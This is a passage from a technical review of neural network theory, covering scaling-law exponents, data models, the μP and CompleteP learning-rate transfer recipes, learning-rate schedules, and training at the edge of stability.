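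The equation for κ justifies the assumption that n examples teach n modes. If the strengths fall as k^−c, with c greater than 1, and there is no penalty, then κ falls as n^−c. It therefore stays about as large as the strength of mode n, the boundary between the modes the model has learned and those it has not. Atanasov and colleagues also show where the simple argument fails. The exponent cannot exceed 2c, because the model never learns even the strong modes perfectly. Noise in the labels can stop the error from falling unless training uses a penalty that shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow. The exponent then depends on the noise and the training method as well as on the power law in the data.

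Most of this was known before the work of Atanasov and colleagues. Their main addition concerns the size of the model, which they represent by the number of random mixtures of the underlying features it can use. The smaller of two numbers, the training examples or these random features, limits performance and sets the main power law. Theorists had generally expected that increasing the larger number would bring only a small correction, proportional to one over that number. Atanasov and colleagues found a further regime in which the random choice of features limits performance even when the features outnumber the examples. Two models with different random features then make noticeably different predictions, and averaging many such models would remove this part of the error. A developer who adds data to a model of fixed size could therefore see the improvement slow down well before the examples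 outnumber the weights.

### Dividing computation between size and data

Training a language model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C a developer who doubles the number of weights must halve the data. Minimizing the loss formula above under this constraint gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)), D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

The best-known measurements of the exponents come from the 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) gives them as a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and reports that a later reanalysis of the same data found a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. A developer with ten times the computation should use 2.8 times the weights and 3.5 times the data according to the original exponents, or 3.3 times the weights and 3.1 times the data according to the reanalysis.

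Maloney, Roberts and Sully reached a similar answer from theory in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). In their model, which also uses random features, increasing weights and data in equal proportion works best. The loss levels off where the power law in the data ends, so the model also predicts when the scaling law should fail. In 2024, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan extended this type of model to include the number of training steps and again found rules for dividing the computation.

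However, not all solvable models support the standard loss formula. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) note that the formula lacks a theoretical basis and in some cases conflicts with results that Paquette and colleagues derived for simple models in 2024. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the formula often fits measured losses much worse than a small neural network trained to interpolate between them, and they recommend using the network instead. The network may give a better estimate of the best division between model size and data, but it does not explain why that division is best.

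### Predicting the exponent from text

The derivation above shows how a power law in the data leads to a power law in the loss, but applying it to a language model would require knowing the strengths of the modes. A language model has no fixed kernel from which to calculate them, because it learns its features during training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* by measuring two properties of the text.

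The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance m between them grows. For each m, the researchers counted how often every pair of tokens occurs at that distance, subtracted the frequency expected by chance, and took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. It fell roughly as m^−β. With D tokens of training text, random sampling produces false correlations of size about D^−½, so a model can detect a real one only if m^−β is larger than that. The greatest useful distance is therefore

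m* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the m tokens before it, falls towards its floor as m^−γ. If a model quickly learns to make good use of every token within the distance m*, the loss above the floor is proportional to (m*)^−γ, which gives

loss above the floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

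| | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the useful context 3.7-fold and reduce the loss to 65% of its previous value. The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error bars over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for each context length coincide after rescaling by β and γ, and the measured curves nearly did. This is stronger evidence than the exponent alone, because many curves have to match at once.

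Cagnetta and colleagues describe the theory as having no free parameters, and they did not adjust β or γ to fit the curve of loss against data. But only β comes from counting tokens. They estimated γ by training models and fitting a power law to the loss against context length for the model trained on the most data. The method therefore does not yet predict a scaling law before any training. It might eventually, since an infini-gram model, which predicts from counts of matching passages, gave similar estimates of the uncertainty.

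On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the researchers' choice to use the first affected the result. For one type of model trained on TinyStories, the curves matched better with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range. The experiments also reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000.

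The treatment of the floor can also affect the fitted exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the losses without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out of a fit can reduce the exponent by more than half. When they included it, small transformers trained on web text gave a data exponent of about 0.5. The texts and models differed, so this does not show that either 0.14 or 0.5 is wrong. But the two figures are not measurements of quite the same thing, and the agreement between theory and experiment on TinyStories and WikiText may not carry over to fits that include a floor.

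### Do the data need a power law?

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the usual assumption that a scaling law must come from a power law in the data. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 connections and generated random walks, which move at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps followed a power law. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next step still did, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size.

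A power law fitted these losses much better than an exponential curve did, with a squared error 24 times smaller for data and 7 times smaller for size. An exponential is a fairly weak alternative, so other curves might fit as well as the power law. The researchers have no theory that predicts the exponent of 0.75. Counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1, so the transformer improves more slowly than this simple method. The experiment shows that loss can follow a power law without one in the data, but power laws in language may still matter for language models.

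A second experiment gave a partial link to language. The researchers trained transformers on real text, then on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the last of which chose each token based only on the one before it. As the text became simpler, the size exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. A later section covers another explanation, based on superposition, that does not require a power law in the data. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

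### The percolation model of data

To explain why so many kinds of data have power laws, Brill uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. Each site stands for a possible input, and neighbouring sites belong to the same cluster if the same rule gives the right output for both. Each cluster is a separate subtask, such as writing sonnets or playing chess. The clusters are small when few sites are filled, but above a critical density one enormous cluster dominates.

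At the critical density, on a grid with more than six dimensions, physicists know the properties of the clusters exactly. The number of clusters of size s falls as s^−5/2, and each cluster is a fractal of dimension 4, however many dimensions the grid has. From this it follows that the kth largest cluster has a size proportional to k^−2. That is the k^−(1+α) of the earlier derivation with α = 1, but the data exponent is different. The chance that a random example falls in cluster k is also proportional to k^−2, so it takes about k² examples to find that cluster. With n examples the model finds about √n clusters, and the loss from the remaining ones is

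Σ_{k>√n} k^−2 ≈ n^−½

The predicted exponent for data is 0.5, higher than the 0.28 or 0.37 measured for Chinchilla. Brill suggests that language models might therefore still become somewhat more data-efficient, but the gap could equally mean that the theory is wrong about language. For size, the measured exponent is 0.34 or 0.35, and the theory predicts either 1 or about 0.39, depending on how one converts weights into degrees of freedom, which it does not specify.

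The density is also a free parameter. Brill argues that people select datasets near the critical density because only those are both useful and feasible to learn. Far below it, there is nothing to generalize from, and far above it, the output depends on too many inputs at once. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the density of a real dataset.

The first tests used nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the answer of the most similar training example. The results matched the theory, but only after Brill fitted a separate scale factor, between 1 and about 20, for each cluster. A follow-up project that Brill supervised, *investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, placed a single cluster in ordinary space. Nearest neighbours again matched the theory well, with a slope of −0.49 against a predicted −0.5. Neural networks matched it much less closely, with slopes of about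 −0.7 and −0.5 in two experiments against a predicted −1. Changing the function that the networks had to learn produced the right slope, but only over narrow ranges, in one case between 1,000 and 10,000.

Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, use the latest version for a different purpose, to check what a network has learned against known hidden values. They divide each cluster into smaller and smaller branches and give each branch a hidden value that contributes to the answer. They could read these values more accurately from a trained network's activations than from the raw inputs. They acknowledge that the model lacks many features of real data, including any way for a whole to be composed of parts, and that it doesn't yet produce tokens.

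The work on scaling exponents therefore differs a good deal in how much it predicts.

| | Measured or assumed first | Predicted | Fitted to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a known kernel | Strength of each mode and the signal it carries | The whole error curve | Nothing |
| Text statistics | Decay of correlations | Data exponent | γ, from a trained model's losses at different context lengths |
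| Random walks | No power law in the data | No numbers | Both exponents |
| Percolation | Critical density, many dimensions | Data exponent of 0.5 | A scale factor for each cluster |

### Why fixed features need too much data

The most important defect of regression models is that they overstate how much data real networks need. Counting modes shows why. In the previous section's example, the answer is the product of two random inputs, each +1 or −1. Adding 998 irrelevant inputs of the same kind gives 499,500 possible pairs. A kernel that treats all the inputs alike gives every pair the same strength, because it was set before training, without information about which pair matters. Kernel regression therefore needs a number of examples comparable to the number of pairs. A network that learns features can increase its weights on the two relevant inputs and ignore the other 998, so it can learn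 from far fewer examples.

Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on a family of tasks in which the answer depends on only a few directions in the input. On Brill and Carlson's data, ridge regression on the raw inputs explained 51% of the variation in the answers for a single cluster and 39% for many clusters, while a small ReLU network explained 94% and 88%, respectively. This comparison is only indirect evidence about the NTK because the regression had no nonlinear features.

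The defect affects exponents as well as the amount of data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for kernel methods, because these cannot learn to use a longer context quickly enough. By contrast, the lecture slides *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories* suggest that, to a first approximation, scaling laws result from having very many random features and don't depend on learning new ones. This could correctly explain why a power law appears but still give the wrong exponent. Simon and colleagues list recent solvable models in which feature learning improves the scaling law, so a regression model can't be relied on to predict the exponent.

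### Why regression works as well as it does

Despite this defect, linear regression often gives the right qualitative picture. In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob notes that it describes double descent and scaling surprisingly well, at least for fairly shallow networks that classify handwritten digits or do modular arithmetic. Vaintrob proposes an explanation based on four assumptions. The first is that a network's features lie in many separate low-dimensional spaces. The second and third are that, within each space, the data are fairly smooth and the right answer is locally close to a linear function. The fourth is that many weight changes affect the output for only a small group of similar inputs, as when a language model learns to complete "Barack" with "Obama". Under these assumptions, each such change amounts to solving a small linear regression.

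This would explain why regression gets the shape of a learning curve right even though the network as a whole is far from linear. It would also explain the defect, because a network has to find the right spaces before the small regressions can begin, and a fixed kernel cannot find them. Vaintrob is not confident in the explanation and offers no experiment, but it could be tested. If it is right, a collection of regressions at different levels of detail should describe a network better than any single regression. Vaintrob sees a resemblance to Brill's clusters, which also have structure at every scale, and would find the explanation more convincing if someone found similar scaling in these small regressions on a real task.

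## Wide networks and learning rates that carry over to larger models

The kernel regression in the previous section describes a network whose weights barely move during training. Whether a very wide network trains this way depends on how its starting weights and learning rates change with its width, the number of neurons in each layer. Theorists worked out this dependence and arrived at the recipe mentioned in the first section, which makes a learning rate that works well for a small network also work well for a much wider one.

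The recipe matters because developers usually find a good learning rate by training the same model several times at different rates, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would rather tune a small model and reuse its learning rate on the large one, but the best rate shifts as the network widens. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 photographs and saw the best rate change about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one, or made its training diverge.

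### One training step in a linear network

Yang, Hu and colleagues explain the shift with a toy model, a linear network with one input, n hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ)x

Each neuron has an input weight uᵢ and an output weight vᵢ. The standard method draws them at random, with input weights of size about 1 and output weights of size about 1/√n. Because the signs are random, the n products largely cancel, so the output starts at about size 1 at any width.

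Suppose that x = 1 and the output is too low by 1. With loss ½(f − y)², where y is the correct output, one step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its partner:

uᵢ → uᵢ + ηvᵢ

vᵢ → vᵢ + ηuᵢ

The output therefore changes by

η Σuᵢ² + η Σvᵢ² + η² Σuᵢvᵢ ≈ η(n + 1)

The first sum has n terms of about 1 each, the second has n terms of about 1/n each, and the last part is negligible when η is small. The neurons' starting contributions largely cancelled, but their changes all move the output in the same direction, so the total change grows with the width.

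To correct the error in one step, the learning rate η must be about 1/(n + 1), or 0.0099 at width 100. At width 10,000, the same rate would change the output by 99 instead of 1.

Lowering the learning rate as the network widens prevents this overshoot, but it nearly stops the hidden layer from learning. The value of hidden neuron i is uᵢx, so it changes only when uᵢ does, and uᵢ changes by just η/√n.

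The solution is to scale the two layers differently. The output weights start at about 1/n, the input weights get a learning rate of ηn, and the output weights get a rate of η/n. The change in the output is then

ηn Σvᵢ² + (η/n) Σuᵢ² ≈ η + η = 2η

at any width, and each input weight moves by about η.

| | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling: η that corrects the error | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
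| Standard scaling: movement of each input weight | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| New scaling: η that corrects the error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New scaling: movement of each input weight | 50% | 50% |

### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy if the hidden representations barely change and rich if they change substantially. A lazy network can still fit its training data, because many tiny changes in the weights add up to a large change in the output. The term "lazy" comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which showed that a model doesn't have to be very wide to train this way. Almost any model whose output starts near zero trains lazily if the output is multiplied by a large enough constant, since very small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.

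Simon and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and turned towards the target network's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

A lazy network cannot learn new features, so it often needs far more examples. Developers therefore need a scaling that keeps training rich as networks widen.

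### The maximal update parameterization

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every scheme in which the starting weights and learning rates vary as powers of the width. They took the width to infinity, where a network is often simpler to describe. Simon and colleagues compare this to the gas laws, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to real containers of gas. Yang and Hu proved that any scheme that keeps training stable and lets the output change leads to either a lazy limit or a rich one, never a mixture. Standard scaling with a suitably reduced learning rate leads to the lazy limit.

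They proposed the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which makes every layer learn as much as it can without the network becoming unstable. They also calculated the infinitely wide μP network for two tasks, word2vec and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. It did better than both the lazy limit and networks of ordinary width.

For a network with several hidden layers, μP uses the following scaling.

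| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | Independent of width | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | ηn | η | η/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | η | η/n | η/n |

Adam, an optimizer commonly used to train language models, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so its learning rates scale differently with width. Transformers also need a change in how they compare pairs of vectors. Developers normally divide the vectors' inner product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Under μP they divide it by d, because training aligns the vectors and the terms of their inner product then add up instead of cancelling, as in the toy model.

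As a network widens under μP, its curve of loss against η approaches a fixed shape, and the η that minimizes the loss approaches a fixed value. Tuning η on a moderately wide network should therefore give nearly the best value for a much wider one. This relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

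### The transfer experiments of 2022

Yang, Hu and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They set up the large model in μP, tuned a smaller version of it (the proxy), and copied the proxy's settings to the large model without tuning it.

| Large model | Proxy | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40 million weights | 4 million | 5 full-size trials | Median score 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning at equal cost |
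| English–German translation, 211 million | 15 million | 3 full-size trials | Median score 26.34, against 26.40 for the standard settings |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one full training run | Test loss 1.683, against 1.731 for published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | Validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 for the original settings |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. In the translation and BERT tests, copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge. For BERT and GPT-3, the researchers changed the depth or the training time as well as the width, or adjusted several settings besides the learning rate, so these experiments test the whole procedure.

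The GPT-3 result is the most impressive but the least well controlled. The tuned model scored about as well as the original GPT-3 model of 13 billion weights. But the researchers discovered after the experiments that their own baseline used a different type of attention. They had also trained the tuned model at a higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging. Either difference could explain part of the gain. The tuned model was also worse on some tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples.

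The procedure doesn't carry over settings that restrain overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. For language models, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that the proxy generally needed a width of at least about 256 and at least about 5,000 training steps.

### Extending the recipe to depth

μP was designed for changes in width, but developers also add layers. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total:

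h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α) F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the total before block ℓ, F is what the block computes, and L is the number of layers. If the blocks' outputs pointed in random directions, their sum would grow as √L, and α = ½ would be enough to keep it from growing with depth. If they lined up, the sum would grow as L, and α would have to be 1.

Researchers disagreed about which value of α to use. An earlier argument concluded that learning rates could not truly transfer across depth for any α, and that ½ worked best in practice. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested α = ½ and α = 1 on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and starting weights stayed stable across depths only with α = 1. The researchers called this version CompleteP because every layer stays rich, whereas with α = ½ the layers become partly lazy as the network gets deeper.

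The researchers then trained models with up to 1.9 billion weights. At that size, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each method used its best combination of width and depth. For models with 179 layers, it needed 34.4% less. CompleteP also made narrow, deep models more competitive. Developers often make a model about 100 times as wide as it is deep, but with CompleteP, models only about 10 times as wide as they were deep were still close to the best. Earlier comparisons may have favoured shallow models partly because the deep ones were badly tuned.

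These savings are evidence that the theory has practical value, though the tuning advantage depends on the training recipe. When Dey and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, with suitable batch sizes and weight decay, the loss depended much less on the learning rate than in their shorter runs. CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

Other researchers have adapted μP to different architectures. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives a version for networks that represent functions as sums of waves. It scales the settings with the number of waves, which accounts for most of the computation.

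### Why a narrow proxy is good enough

An argument about infinite width cannot explain why a proxy only 256 neurons wide works. Yang, Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if the proxy were close to the infinite limit in every respect, it would perform as well as the large model, and nobody would need to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a much smaller width than the loss does.

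Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, first proved that the best learning rate η approaches a fixed nonzero value as width grows under μP. The proof covers linear networks of any depth trained by gradient descent on squared error. After one step, the output is a polynomial in η. Under μP, only the linear term keeps a fixed size as width grows, while the other terms shrink to zero, so the loss approaches a parabola in η with a fixed lowest point. For a single training example with inputs of typical size 1, the best rate approaches 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. This matches the toy model above, which has two trained layers and a best rate of ½. Under standard scaling, the best rate goes to zero as width grows.

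Hayou also proved that, for any fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate settles as width grows, provided the limiting loss curve has a single lowest point. Hayou bounded the speed only for one step, where the error in the rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for width n. In simulations of that case, the error shrank faster than this beyond a width of about 1,000, for reasons Hayou could not explain.

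*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) looked to sharpness, the curvature of the loss, to explain why the best learning rate carries over to wider networks. Under μP, sharpness followed almost the same course during training at every width, but under the scaling that leads to lazy training, it fell as the network widened. Sharpness limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable, so its consistency under μP is a plausible reason for the best rate to stay the same. However, the largest stable rate need not be the best one, and the connection between them remains unclear.

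Ghosh, Wu and Bietti made the puzzle precise in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) by comparing two quantities. The loss gap is how much worse the best network of width n is than the best infinitely wide one. The excess loss is how much higher the infinitely wide network's loss is with the learning rate tuned at width n than with its own best rate. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so the excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if the excess loss shrinks faster than the loss gap as n grows. They proved that this is exactly when tuning a small model makes better use of a large amount of compute than tuning the final model.

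They found examples of both outcomes. In a regression with random features, like those in the previous section, the tuned setting was the penalty on large weights. The loss gap shrank as 1/n and the extra loss from transfer shrank at least as fast as 1/n², so making the model ten times wider reduced the loss gap by a factor of 10 and the extra loss by a factor of about 100 or more. But when a two-layer ReLU network was trained to classify points as inside or outside a sphere in 64 dimensions, the best learning rate kept changing as the network widened. The extra loss from transfer seemed to shrink no faster than the loss gap even with μP, so μP alone does not guarantee useful transfer.

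To explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow language model usually works for wider ones, Ghosh and colleagues split each training update into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the remaining ones. They trained small transformers on Wikipedia text at widths from 128 to 2,048. The top 60 directions in each layer accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, which made those models better, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. The top directions therefore largely determine the best rate, and the rate tuned at width 128 was nearly optimal at every larger width.

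This is the most complete answer to the puzzle so far, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative. When they replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over many directions, the top directions were less stable across widths and the learning rate from width 128 worked noticeably worse for wide models. The explanation predicts this, since Muon relies less on a few dominant directions.

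A further difficulty is that developers usually train larger models for longer. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, studied a linear network with one trained layer and let the number of training steps T grow with the width n. They proved that transfer is fast if T grows more slowly than √n and the data meet certain conditions. In practice, T usually grows much faster. At a fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as n², so if a developer increases the data in proportion and keeps the batch size fixed, T also grows roughly as n². The theorem does not cover such cases, but it gives only a sufficient condition, so transfer may still be fast.

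Sakai and Imaizumi also found that transfer is never fast when all the modes of the data have the same strength. The best learning rate still converges as 1/√n, but the loss gap shrinks as quickly as the extra loss from transferring the rate. Both become extremely small, so this failure would matter little in practice, but it shows that a stable learning rate is not enough to make transfer fast.

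### Schedules and convex optimization

μP sets the overall size of the learning rate, but developers also change the rate during training according to a schedule. A cosine schedule lowers it along a smooth curve. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it constant, and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. Developers found both schedules largely by experiment.

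Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared them with a theorem about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. The theorem gives an upper limit on the remaining loss after T steps of stochastic gradient descent. For a constant learning rate, the limit is

(DG/√T) × √(2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1))

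where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G is the largest typical size of the gradient. The sum grows slowly, like the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this growth. At 50,000 steps, the formulas give about 3.5DG/√T for a constant rate and 2.7DG/√T when the cooldown takes up the last fifth of training.

Although the loss of a neural network is not convex, the curve of this limit over time closely resembles the measured loss of a language model with 210 million weights, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. The drop also appears in a convex problem with only two weights, so it does not require anything specific to neural networks. The theory also correctly predicts that the best learning rate for a cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for warmup-stable-decay, and that the best rate falls as 1/√T as the training length T increases.

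These results were known before the theory explained them, but Schaipp and colleagues also used the theory to choose new schedules. They considered how to extend a run whose learning rate had been tuned for 50,000 steps. According to the theory, the rate for the added part should be 0.525 times the original if the run is doubled and 0.375 times if it is quadrupled. In models with 124 and 210 million weights, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the original rate. Matching this small gain at the original rate would have taken about 6% or 7% more training. The theory also predicted how the best rate changes with the length of the cooldown, and the measurements matched almost perfectly.

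The agreement is unexplained. The theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, while most of the experiments used a version of Adam, and Schaipp and colleagues do not know why a convex theory fits a non-convex problem. They do find that the predicted drop largely disappears if the gradients shrink to zero during training.

### Is the larger theory necessary?

The first section mentioned an objection from *Quick paper review* that people could have found μP by experiment or from a simple toy model. Good evidence supports both routes. The one-step calculation above gives the right scaling for a network with one hidden layer. Dey and colleagues also cite empirical methods that normalize the size of each layer's outputs and updates and yield rules consistent with μP.

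Anyone who raises this objection accepts that a toy model is enough, so it is an argument against needing an elaborate theory more than against toy models. The larger theory did add results, including the proof that every workable scaling is either lazy or rich. For depth, however, theoretical arguments supported different values of α, and researchers needed experiments to choose between them.

The review also reports, based on conversations with engineers, that academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. It is unclear how far this applies to μP, which the review treats as the main exception to its complaint. Companies have invested in μP. Microsoft released software for it in 2022, and several of the researchers behind CompleteP work at Cerebras, which makes computers for training AI. But Hayou says standard scaling is still the common practice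 and cites mixed results for μP on language and image models. The title of one paper Hayou cites, by Kosson and colleagues (2025), suggests that weight decay may matter more than μP for transferring learning rates.

Companies seldom publish the settings of their largest models, so a few conversations or papers can't establish how widely engineers use μP. The public evidence shows that μP can save a good deal of tuning and that some industrial researchers use and extend it, but not that it has become standard or that engineers need the theory of infinite width to use it.

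## Curvature models and training at the edge of stability

μP tells developers how to carry a good learning rate from one network to another, but it doesn't explain what makes a rate too large. The textbook explanation comes from a toy model with one weight, and real networks behave differently from what it predicts. A model with two variables explains much of the difference.

### One weight and one curvature

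Suppose the loss is L(x) = ½λx², a parabola with its lowest point at zero. The curvature λ measures how quickly the slope changes as x changes. The slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

With η = 0.1, a curvature of 18 gives a factor of −0.8. Each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it, and after ten steps the error is 11% of its original size. A curvature of 22 gives a factor of −1.2, so each step lands farther from the minimum, and after ten steps the error has grown sixfold. The boundary between the two outcomes is a curvature of λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

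The loss of a network has a different curvature in each direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, records them all, and its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a single direction with a curvature above 2/η would make training diverge. For other losses, a standard theorem guarantees that if the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least

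η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖²

This guarantee is strongest at η = 1/ℓ and disappears at η = 2/ℓ. Textbook theory therefore implies that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

### What real networks do

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples, avoiding the randomness of small batches. In their main experiments, they trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at a range of learning rates. They trained each network with squared error and again with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also tested a transformer on Wikipedia text, a deep linear network, and three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10.

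The same pattern appeared throughout. The sharpness rose as training went on, which the researchers call progressive sharpening. When it passed 2/η, the weights began to move along the sharpest direction in growing oscillations, as they would on a parabola. In one network the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fell over the long run, though it often rose from one step to the next. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

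The learning rate determines where the sharpness levels off. When the researchers cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness rose again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. They also tried momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. In its classic form, with the common setting of 0.9, momentum raises the parabola's threshold from 2/η to 3.8/η. With momentum, the networks' sharpness again rose to the threshold predicted from the parabola.

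Keeping the sharpness below the threshold would make training extremely slow. When the researchers trained a VGG image network with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. To stay stable at that sharpness, ordinary gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and would take at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. Resetting the rate to one over the current sharpness at every step, the best value according to the theorem, also worked worse than fixing it at one over the initial sharpness.

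The sharpness rises less, however, in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It does not rise at all in the infinitely wide lazy networks of the previous section, because their curvature barely changes. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A parabola can't explain why training at the edge of stability doesn't diverge, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that variation in the curvature of a network's loss, which appears in the third-order term of its Taylor expansion, prevents divergence.

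Suppose the weights are at a distance x from a point θ, along the sharpest direction. If the loss has no slope in that direction at θ, it is approximately

L ≈ L(θ) + ½S(θ)x²

where S(θ) is the sharpness. Moving θ changes S as well, so the second term has a slope of its own, ½x²∇S, where ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against this slope and so lowers the sharpness. Because the effect depends on x², it is the same on both sides of the oscillation. The sideways movements therefore cancel from one step to the next, while the pushes towards lower sharpness add up. It is as if a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley drifted towards the wider end.

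Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two equations:

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. Training then goes through a repeating cycle.

1. While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises by ηα at each step.
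2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it.
4. The sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

The table follows one cycle with η = 0.1 and α = β = 1, treating the steps as a smooth curve.

| Point in the cycle | Sharpness | Size of oscillation |
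|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| Sharpness at its highest | 22.1 | 1.41 |
| Oscillation at its largest | 20.0 | 3.82 |
| Sharpness at its lowest | 17.9 | 1.41 |

After a change of variables, these equations become the predator-prey equations from ecology. The oscillation corresponds to the predators, which multiply when prey is plentiful and then reduce its numbers.

With this mechanism, called self-stabilization, gradient descent behaves almost as if it were minimizing the loss under the constraint that the sharpness stay at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that training stays close to this constrained path under conditions they checked on standard networks. However, their analysis allows only one direction to reach the threshold, and it assumes progressive sharpening instead of explaining it.

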